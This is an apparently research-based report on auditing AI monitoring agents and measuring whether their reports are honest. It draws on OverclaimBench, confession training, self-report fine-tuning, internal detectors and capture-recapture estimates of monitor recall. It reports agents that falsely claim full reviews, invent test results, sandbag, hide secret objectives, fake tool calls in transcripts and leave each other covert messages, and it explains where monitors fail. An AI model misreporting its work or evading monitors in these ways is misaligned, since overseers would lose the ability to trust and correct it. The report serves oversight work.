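Nothing stopped the agents from finishing, since the tools worked and the files for every task fit within each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The prompts contained no pressure to cheat. They also included a request that each agent explain how it had scoped its review, which makes it harder to excuse an agent for not reporting a gap in its coverage.

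The researchers tested 12 models, with 20 runs per model on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, so there were 1,140 runs instead of 1,200. The eight proprietary models ran in their own developers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

The test for whether an agent had covered a file was lenient. The researchers counted a file as "touched" if any line found only in that file appeared in a tool result, even if it came up in a keyword search. They also gave the agent credit for anything read by its subagents, the other agents to which it delegated parts of the work.

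When an agent left files untouched, a language model compared the agent's report with a list of those files and gave the report one of three labels. A report was an "admission" if it disclosed the gap, an "omission" if it left the gap out, and an "explicit overclaim" if it falsely claimed a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two "misleading".

| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
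|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
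| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| All | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those runs (80.4%), or about 55% of all runs, the report was misleading. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs, so a stricter test would have counted more reviews as incomplete.

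Grok-4.6 made few false claims but left out the gap in more than half of its runs. A company that counted only false claims would rank it the most honest of the 12 models, although its reports were misleading more often than Claude Opus 5's.

### Missed defects and false claims of coverage

The planted defects show whether the unread files mattered. The table covers every defect in every run.

| Coverage and report | Defects missed | Share missed |
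|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32% |
| Incomplete, gap left out | 273 of 650 | 42% |
| Incomplete, falsely claimed as complete | 720 of 1,237 | 58% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 367 of 478 | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed an even higher share, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. So the reader of an honest report knows that someone still has to check the rest, but can't take the honesty as a sign of good detection.

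The false claim doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when every line needed to recognize it had appeared in their tool results, and 2% of the time when any of those lines was missing. The 1.8 figure also pools tasks of different difficulty, so a company couldn't apply it as a constant to its own monitor.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether delegation helps. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, they either required subagents or prohibited them. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 87% to 97%, and the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. Misleading reports fell from 46% of runs to about 31% because far fewer reviews were incomplete (195 instead of 342), although the misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%. A company would probably be right to require subagents, as long as it still checks the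 log.

### How far the OverclaimBench results apply

The 67.9% figure doesn't estimate how often agents skip files in ordinary work. The researchers made the tasks demanding, with large collections of files and scattered evidence, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results less favorable to that model. The five tasks are also a small selection, and having each agent repeat them doesn't broaden it.

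The labels for misleading reports depend on one language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91% of them. Its verdicts were therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong. The coverage figures are the strongest part of the study because a program computes them from the log, without relying on a model's judgment.

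Outsiders can't easily check the rest, because Smyth and colleagues are keeping the files and defects private so that future models don't learn them in training. They plan to share them only with vetted researchers. This is a sensible precaution, but it will slow replication.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training may reward an agent for appearing to finish a task without checking that it did. A company that relies on an agent's report has the same problem whatever the cause.

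### Why a short report can be a good one

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in real work, using a public collection of coding sessions called SWE-chat. Their formula is:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report matches) / (all logged actions)

In the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a report, the reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agents' actions.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions and its report had four claims. The formula matches each claim to at most one action, so even four accurate claims could cover only about 7% of that session. If an agent updates 12 configuration files in 12 steps and accurately reports this in one claim, the formula can count 11 of those steps as omitted.

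Omission in the agent's reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a high omission score is nearly useless as a warning that the work turned out badly.

A summary should leave out detail, but not anything that would change the reader's decision. A monitoring agent doesn't have to list 600,000 tool calls, but it does have to disclose how many of the sessions it opened. For example, "Opened 600,000 of 1,000,000 sessions and found no issues in those" is short and complete enough to act on.

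Claims about outcomes deserve more attention than the length of the report. They made up 32% of the claims in the study, and some were not based on any action the agent took. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had never run a test. Its log contained only reads and searches of the test files.

### How often developers encounter misreporting

OverclaimBench used constructed tasks, so it can't show how common misreporting is in ordinary use. The best-known field count comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes, of which about 3,600 (22.58%) involved inaccurate self-reporting. These occurred in at most about 18% of the sessions, and in fewer if some sessions had more than one.

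The share of episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of objections fell, so agents may not have been misreporting more often. The growth also wasn't statistically significant within command-line tools or code editors separately. Misreporting was more common among objections in command-line sessions, which make up more of the data in later months, so the change in tools may explain some of the growth.

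Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reported failures. The agent misrepresented something in 17.3% of these failures, including 10.3% in which it reported actions it had never taken. These shares describe what people post about. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of the users had experienced it.

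The survey helps explain why complaints are a poor measure. Users rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice, and they rated false reports of work as both severe and hard to notice. A developer who believes a false report doesn't object or post about it. Counting complaints therefore misses the reports that fooled someone, just as judging a monitor by its flags misses the cases it failed to flag.

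Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of 435 reports against the records of the work, whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. This is probably the most useful field estimate, though it covers errors of very different importance, and there may be more errors among the claims left unresolved. Their sample came from SWE-chat, as did all of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions and more than a quarter of those in the study of developers' objections. The three studies are therefore not independent, and they mostly describe developers who agreed to publish their sessions.

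None of this work studied an agent deployed to monitor risk. Such an agent may be more likely to report checking cases that it skipped, because most of its cases are harmless and skipping them rarely has a visible consequence. By contrast, running a program often shows a developer that a bug fix didn't work.

### A procedure for auditing a monitoring agent

An auditor can adapt these methods to a risk monitor in six steps:

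1. List the cases the agent should have examined, using a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the billing records.
2. Split the agent's report into separate claims.
3. Match each claim to evidence in the execution log.
4. Compute coverage from the contents of the tool results.
5. Compare that figure with the coverage the agent reported, and look for gaps it didn't disclose.
6. Test the agent on inputs that are empty or unreadable.

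The matching in the third step depends on the type of claim. A claim that the agent did something needs a log entry for that action on the named file or session. A claim that the agent did not do something needs a complete log with no such entry. A claim about an outcome needs an action that verified the outcome, which may be missing even when the agent did related work.

The evidence also has to be about the thing the report describes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that sent out a software fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version. A monitoring agent would make the same error if it reviewed Monday's records and presented the result as Tuesday's.

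Suppose an agent has to review 500 sessions. The auditor's worksheet might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed all 500 sessions" | Content from each session | Content from 310 sessions | False |
| "Did not change any alert settings" | No changes to the settings | No changes | Supported |
| "Searched outgoing messages for customer data" | A search that ran correctly | A search with a misspelled field name, which returned nothing | Unsupported |
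| "No issues found" | A review of all 500 sessions | Content from 310 sessions | Unsupported for the other 190 |

Simple rules can settle some of these matches. For example, if a claim names a file, a program can search the log for that name. Such rules decided 45% of the claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, and a language model judged nearly all the others.

With good instructions, models can check an agent's report against the record fairly well. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that looks for the kinds of false claim they had found in earlier sessions. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of those that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. An auditor could use such a detector to decide which claims to check by hand. *LEDGER* (2026) describes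 a tool that runs alongside an agent and links each claim to the tool calls, outputs and files behind it, which makes the claims easier to check.

### Computing coverage from what the tools returned

In the fourth step, the auditor should check what each tool call returned, not just count the calls, because a successful call can return only part of what the agent requested. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". An auditor who looked only at the request would put coverage at 100%, when the agent had received 10% of the records.

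Counting a case as read once a risk monitor has seen one line of it is too lenient. An agent's session may contain thousands of lines, and the risky act may be a single command near the end. In OverclaimBench, 18% of the runs that touched every file still read less than half of the unique lines. The auditor should therefore report both the share of sessions the monitor saw any part of and the share it saw in full.

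Because coverage limits recall, an agent that saw content from only 62% of sessions can't have a recall much above 62% if risky sessions are just as common in the sessions it didn't see. The auditor can calculate this limit on the day of the review, whereas reading a random sample large enough to support the same conclusion could take months.

### Testing with empty and unreadable inputs

An agent can open every record on its list and still see nothing useful. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) describes an example from a commercial database of companies and their staff. A search for people at the level "vp" returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned none, because the vendor doesn't use that term, and the database gave no error. An agent that searches for risky sessions with the wrong term would likewise get zero results and could report "No issues found".

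Agents handle hidden tool failures much worse than obvious ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into agents' tools in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where none existed, so in some of the 58.8% they may have reported a problem without detecting the fault.

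An auditor can test for this by mixing a few special inputs in with the ordinary ones:

- an empty session file
- a session that the agent doesn't have permission to open
- a long session that the tool cuts off partway through
- a search that returns nothing because of a wrong field name
- a complete, harmless session, to check for invented problems

*AgentAbstain* (2026) offers a suitable standard for passing. When a necessary tool fails, the agent should report the failure and either state that it can't complete the task or label the parts of its output that nobody can verify. It fails if it invents the missing information, or works around the problem and presents the result as complete. If testers make 50 of 1,000 sessions unreadable, a passing report would list 950 sessions as reviewed and identify the other 50 as unreadable.

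*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that gave the agent a way to report a failure cut this rate about tenfold, so a clearer instruction may be enough. But according to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), most agents did not act on a warning about a bad result unless they had permission to abstain. Having the surrounding software withhold the bad result was more reliable. To report coverage, a company could likewise have software, rather than the agent, fill in the number of sessions reviewed.

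### What a log cannot show

A log can show that text reached an agent, but not that the agent understood it. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report 17% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence. The researchers also gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it had corrected the faulty step in its restatement without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The log would show that the model had received the whole file, but the researchers could tell that it had not checked the proof properly only because they had planted the defect.

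Logs also don't record why an agent reached a conclusion. As *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, a log can show that an agent retrieved a document without showing which passage supported its claim. If a monitor clears a session after reading 40 pages, the auditor may not be able to tell whether a suspicious paragraph on one of them affected the decision.

An auditor can't resolve some claims because the evidence lies outside the log. Yang and colleagues set aside 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records didn't establish what state the work had been in. The auditor should count such claims separately, since missing evidence doesn't make a claim false. Incomplete logs can also make an honest agent look dishonest. If subagents read half of the sessions and their records are stored elsewhere, the main log will show only 50% coverage, even when the agent truthfully reports that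 every session was read.

The method assumes that the agent can't alter the log, but this isn't guaranteed. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Some agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A company should therefore have separate software record each call where the tool receives it, and store the log somewhere the agent can't write to.

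## Can an agent's own admissions be relied on?

Some researchers think developers can train models to admit their failures when asked. Asking would add only one question to each task, and it could reveal shortcuts that leave no trace in a log, such as marking a session safe based on a guess. Others object that the admission comes from the same model that wrote the misleading report, so the auditor would have to verify it too.

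The two sides disagree mainly about what to conclude when an agent admits nothing. The agent in the earlier worksheet claimed to have reviewed 500 sessions but had content from only 310. If it admits this when asked, the company can have someone review the other 190 the same day. If it says it followed every instruction, the company has to decide whether it still needs to check the log.

### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

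OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method with five steps:

1. The model answers a request in the ordinary way.
2. A system message asks the model for a "confession" about that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, including implied ones. It assesses whether the answer satisfied each of them, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
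4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, by checking how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and whether it covers the uncertainties.
5. Training applies that score to the confession alone. The answer earns its own reward for correctness, helpfulness and so on, and an admission can't reduce it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to satisfy a grader, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it listed the word-count requirement as an instruction it had failed to follow.

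The reward model can score confessions without information about whether the answer broke a rule. This matters because developers often lack that information, and if they had it, they could penalize the answer directly.

### Why honesty might earn the higher reward

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that learns to fool the grader of its answers usually won't learn to fool the grader of its confessions, because admitting a failure is easier than defending a lie. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance. Training will then favor cheating. In its confession, the model could lie again and perhaps fool the grader half the time. Or it could show how it cheated, which is easy to write and easy to check. An honest confession earns more reward than a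 lie if the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this by deliberately using a grader that was bad at counting words. As training went on, the model got better at exploiting the grader's mistakes with answers like the letter above. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

This result is encouraging, but a word count is easy to check once the model has pointed out the problem. In the discussion under the post by Barak and colleagues, one commenter asked about subtler misbehavior, such as tampering with a measurement. Suppose the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. The model then gets full reward 99.9% of the time if it admits only a few small faults and 95% of the time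 if it admits the tampering, so training would teach it not to admit the tampering.

The researchers replied that they were adding a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering and looking at ways to give the grader more computing power than the model. By the commenter's numbers, the penalty would have to be about 49 times the ordinary reward for honesty to be the model's better strategy. If the grader never noticed the tampering, no penalty would be enough. The argument for confessions is therefore strongest for blatant cheating and weakest for misbehavior that a grader couldn't find without help.

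### What the 4.4% is a share of

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes 12 evaluations that OpenAI's researchers ran on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model. The evaluations tested whether the model followed instructions, resisted attempts to make it break its rules and gave accurate answers. One included an impossible task, a script that had to run in essentially zero seconds. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved.

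OpenAI's headline figure is a "false negative" probability of 4.4%, averaged over the evaluations. OpenAI defines a false negative as the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing to it, so the 4.4% is a share of all responses, including those where the model had nothing to confess. A miss rate usually means the share of misbehaving responses that the model didn't confess to.

The researchers reported an average confession rate of 74.3%. If this is a share of the misbehaving responses, like the result for the 12 evaluations, the miss rate is about 26%. The table shows how both figures can be true of the same 1,000 responses.

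| | Confessed | Did not confess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved | 127 | 44 | 171 |
| Complied | not given | not given | 829 |

The 44 unconfessed failures are 4.4% of the 1,000 responses but 26% of the estimated 171 in which the model misbehaved. The estimate is calculated from these two percentages, which are averages over evaluations in which the model misbehaved at different rates, so the real total could be quite different.

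A reader who takes 4.4% as the miss rate will expect far too much of confessions when misbehavior is common. About 55% of the reports in OverclaimBench were misleading. If those agents had confessed at the same 74.3% rate, about 14% of all reports would have been misleading with no confession, rather than 4.4%.

The miss rate also varies between kinds of misbehavior. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, across the five evaluations that tested for hallucination (stating something false as fact), the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of responses and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, a miss rate of about 7%. But the four published shares add up to only 95.3%. If all the missing responses were unconfessed hallucinations, the miss rate would be about 16%.

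### Failures that a model doesn't confess

OpenAI reports that when the model failed to confess, it was nearly always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but a company that relies on a monitoring agent also needs to know about unintentional mistakes. Even an honest agent that wrongly judges a risky session harmless has, as far as it can tell, nothing to confess, so confessions can't measure recall.

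Confessions are also limited by the questions developers ask. Barak and colleagues think a model's chain of thought is more likely than its confessions to reveal problems nobody anticipated. If no rule forbids saving customer records in a shared calendar, an agent that does so could list every instruction and truthfully report that it followed them all. But confessions worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they may remain useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

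The researchers also compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. They used a judge model to sort the confessions into five categories, ranging from a clear admission that the bad behavior had broken an objective to a claim that the behavior never happened. After training, clear admissions became much more common when the model had behaved badly, and confessions changed little when it had behaved well.

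The exception was a test of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly. In this test, the model learned that a score above 50% would stop its developers from releasing it. Clear admissions became less common after training. In most of these failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below 50%. That admission would be enough for an auditor to reopen the case, but an auditor who read only the confession might conclude that the model was bad at the task.

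### When the admission itself is false

Models can also admit to things they didn't do. In OpenAI's hallucination evaluations, the model falsely confessed in 11% of responses, which was about 22% of its confessions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares two ways of getting models to describe their hidden behaviors. With the older method, 59% of all responses described a distinctive behavior that wasn't the model's hidden behavior. The newer method reduced this to 29%.

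When a risk monitor admits to an error it didn't make, it usually does less harm than when it fails to admit a real one. If an agent wrongly admits to skipping 20 sessions, someone can check the log and see that it opened them. False admissions become more harmful if an agent admits to something after every task, because staff will soon stop reading the admissions.

### Teaching a model to admit small errors

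A harder test is whether a model will admit something that its instructions tell it to hide. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried this in *Spilling the Beans* with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two versions of each, 770 examples in total. In one version, the model answers correctly and then, when asked, confirms that its answer was true. In the other, it answers incorrectly and then admits that its answer was false.

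The researchers then gave the model four much longer tasks, each with a secret second objective and lasting 20 to 150 turns. For example, while organizing a day trip, the model had to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. The researchers instructed it to keep the second objective confidential, and afterwards asked it whether it had hidden goals.

The untrained model always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely admitted one in at most 1% of the runs where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, was 0.98, compared with zero for the untrained model. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. When the researchers also gave it an innocent cover story to tell, the share of true details it revealed didn't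 change in three of the four tasks.

The researchers investigated why training a model to admit wrong answers to school questions also, surprisingly, led it to admit secret objectives in long tasks. When they trained it only to admit errors that someone else had written into the conversation, it no longer revealed any details of those objectives, so it apparently has to learn to admit its own mistakes. They also used questions so hard that the model firmly believed its wrong answers. Training its admissions to match the correct answers mostly removed the carry-over to secret objectives, while training them to match its own beliefs restored much of it. The method therefore seems to teach a model to report what it believes, which leaves out errors it hasn't noticed.

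The 0.98 also doesn't measure how accurately a model reports its actions. The researchers scored an admission as correct if they had given the model a secret objective, whether or not it had carried the objective out, and success rates at carrying it out ranged from 45% to 100%. A company asking its monitoring agent "Did you review all 500 sessions?" needs an account of what the agent did. The researchers also note that an objective written into the instructions may be easier to admit than one a model picked up during training.

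Some of the effect may come from the model becoming less obedient to system instructions. An honest answer in these tests meant disobeying those instructions, and after training the model followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids changing the model's ordinary work by putting the honest behavior in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its task.

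Training a model to admit misbehavior may still disrupt its work less than training it not to misbehave. OpenAI found that when it trained a model to ignore malicious instructions, the model's compliance with harmless system instructions fell from 97% to 4%. A method OpenAI calls self-incrimination, which only makes misbehavior visible, did not cause this drop.

### Looking for false reports in a model's internal signals

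A third option is to look inside the model instead of asking it. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a detector for one kind of false report, in which an agent claims or implies that it completed a task when it didn't. They collected 3,210 runs from three open-weight models, including tasks where everything worked and tasks where the agent couldn't succeed, for instance because the file it had to download didn't exist. An honest report of failure counted as faithful, and so did an answer from another source if the agent disclosed the substitution. People labeled 940 of the runs as unfaithful.

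Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The detector takes these numbers from one layer at the first step of the task, at the last few steps before the report and at the report itself. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) turns them into a risk score between 0 and 1. The detector can also score the run at every step, so it can give a warning before the agent has written its report.

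| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the best language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 73% | 88% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 83% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemma3-12B-it | 75% | 84% | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The internal detector beat the judges on all three models, but the judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, both well behind current models. Yang and colleagues' detector, which reads the record and runs on GPT-6 Astra, had similar recall to the internal detector and higher precision. The two studies used different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a modern judge might well match the internal detector.

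Precision would also be lower in most deployments, because unfaithful runs would be less common than in the study, where they made up about 30% of the total. The figures for Qwen3-14B imply that the detector wrongly flags about one faithful run in seven. At that rate, if only 5% of a company's reports were unfaithful, about three out of four warnings would be false alarms.

Xu and colleagues also used the score to correct agents while they worked. When the score rose above 0.5, the system prompted the agent to check whether it had obtained the evidence it needed. On the impossible tasks, averaged over two models and three prompts, this reduced unfaithful reports from 57% to 16%. Telling the agent to report its limitations honestly also helped a lot. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the rate from 74% to 33% without any detector.

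The detector makes mistakes, so it can't replace a log. One task asked for an ingredient named in a presentation, but the presentation contained only random text. The agent made up the answer "Philosopher's Stone", and the detector gave it a risk score of 0.0004. In a different run, the agent corrected its report to admit that it had never obtained the document, but the score stayed at 0.77.

The detector also transferred poorly to unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers left web research out of the training data, it did no better than chance on those tasks for Qwen3-8B. It improved sharply after they added up to 36 labeled examples. Each model needs its own detector, and a company needs access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out most rented models. The researchers did not test agents trained to evade the detector.

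### The measurement that would settle it

The two sides agree on more than their arguments suggest. OpenAI accepts that a confused model won't confess, and that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. The commenter who raised the problem of subtle tampering expects confession training to help with blatant cheating. Either side can think admissions are worth collecting without treating silence as proof of good work.

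It is still disputed how many unfaithful reports a deployed agent would admit to. None of these experiments measured that, because they all used constructed tasks. A company could measure it by drawing a random sample of its agent's finished tasks and asking the agent for a confession after each one. Auditors who hadn't seen the confessions would then compare each report with the execution log, and the company would publish the share of unfaithful reports that the agent had admitted to.

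Yang and colleagues' sample of 435 coding reports included 162 with a false or unsupported claim, enough to have given a useful estimate of how often the agent admits to such claims. If it had admitted to 120 of the 162, or 74%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 81%. If only 5% of reports were unfaithful, auditors would have to check about 3,200 reports to find 162 unfaithful ones.

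The auditors should also count how many times the agent admitted something that their own check of the log had missed and that further investigation confirmed. This would test the claim that confessions reveal things no log shows. If there were many such admissions, a company would have good reason to ask for confessions even if it already audited every log.

If an agent admitted 98% of its false reports, and kept doing so after each model update, a company could reasonably audit only a small sample of the tasks where it admitted nothing. At 74%, the company would still have to compare every report with the log. Ordinary software can do this comparison cheaply for claims about coverage.

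## Do known cases resemble the ones that were missed?

An execution log can show that a monitor read every session, but the monitor may still have misjudged some of them. In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well it was catching misbehavior by its staff's AI coding agents. According to the technology news site IT Brief Australia, the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites OpenAI as reporting that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored.

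OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is 100% recall on the cases people found themselves. But this result "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases of misbehavior", according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had found novel vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring during three weeks of testing.

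GovAI's objection applies to any score on known cases. A high score implies few misses only if the unknown cases are as easy to catch as the known ones. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic tested the monitor it uses during training on known reward hacks (ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended), and the monitor reliably detected about 90% of them. If it detected only 10% of the hacks that don't resemble the known ones, the share of all hacks it detected would depend on how common those unfamiliar hacks are.

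| Share of all reward hacks that resemble the known ones | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% |

A test on known hacks gives the same 90% in all three rows.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases nobody has found. Biologists use it to count wild animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists apply it to two lists of patients, such as hospital records and laboratory results.

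With a risk monitor, the first list is the risky cases it flagged and the second is the risky cases people reported. If n1 and n2 are the numbers on the two lists and m is the number on both, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the monitor finds 400 risky sessions and people report 50, of which the monitor also found 40. The monitor found 80% of the reported sessions. If it also found 80% of all risky sessions, there are 400 / 0.8, or 500, in total.

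| | Reported by people | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 90 (estimated) | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The estimated recall is 400 / 500, which equals 40 / 50, the share of people's reports that the monitor caught. Capture-recapture therefore gives the same recall as a back-test on the 50 reports. It also estimates the number of undiscovered cases, but both methods assume that the reported cases are typical.

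If all 50 reports are among the monitor's flags, the formula gives 400 × 50 / 50 = 400, so the monitor appears to have missed nothing. OpenAI claims this kind of complete overlap for its employees' reports. Even if those reports were typical, the strength of the evidence would depend on how many there were. Flagging all 50 of 50 reported cases is consistent with a recall as low as 93%, and flagging all ten of ten with a recall as low as 69%.

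*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) sets out the conditions for using the formula. For a risk monitor, they include the following:

- Both lists cover the same population, for example all sessions in March.
- Someone can match the lists perfectly. If five of the 40 shared sessions go unmatched because an employee gave the wrong date, the estimated total rises from 500 to 571.
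- On at least one list, every risky session has the same chance of appearing.
- Appearing on one list doesn't change a session's chance of appearing on the other.

A list that reviewers made by reading a random sample of all sessions would meet the third condition, so the formula would work even if some sessions were much harder for the monitor to catch than others. A list of cases that employees happened to notice probably doesn't meet that condition.

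The two lists cannot show whether the last condition, independence, holds. They supply only three counts (40, 360 and 10 in the example), which are compatible with any number of undiscovered sessions. The same paper concludes that the design of the lists is therefore very important.

### When people and the monitor miss the same cases

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 risky sessions are easy to spot and 600 are hard. The monitor catches nearly all the easy ones and very few of the hard ones. People report only easy ones.

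| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky sessions | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Reported by people | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On both lists | 95 | 0 | 95 |

The formula gives 400 × 100 / 95, or about 421 risky sessions, and a recall of 95%, but the true recall is 40%. More reports of easy sessions wouldn't fix this. If people reported all 400 easy sessions, 380 would be on both lists and the estimate would still be 421, but its confidence interval would be narrower, which would make it look more trustworthy.

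*On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence that comes from communication between the lists from dependence that comes from the people or events on them. An employee who reports a session after hearing about an alert creates the first kind. In this example, nobody copied anyone else's list, and the mix of easy and hard sessions creates the second kind. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) makes the same point about individuals who differ in how easily both lists capture them.

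The estimate can also be far too high. If employees don't bother to report sessions that the monitor has already flagged, perhaps only ten of their 50 reports will match a flag, and the formula will give 2,000 risky sessions. But in disease surveillance, lists often overlap more than they would by chance, according to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017). Monitor flags and employee reports probably do too, since an agent that deletes someone's files is conspicuous to both the monitor and employees. An estimate based on employees' reports is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

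OpenAI's later experience shows how much missed cases can differ from known ones. Its March figures covered internal coding. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI states that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had historically focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. The incident began in research workloads, where in May agents in training runs started leaving each other messages in a store of software packages. This doesn't make the March figures wrong, but employees' reports about coding agents gave no information about what agents were doing in training and evaluation.

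### Detectors that fail for different reasons

One reply is to compare detectors that have different weaknesses. Two versions of the same monitor would be a poor choice, because they read the same text using similar models and probably overlook many of the same sessions. If they flag 400 and 410 risky sessions, with 395 in common, the formula gives a total of 415. That implies the first version missed only 15, which is probably too low.

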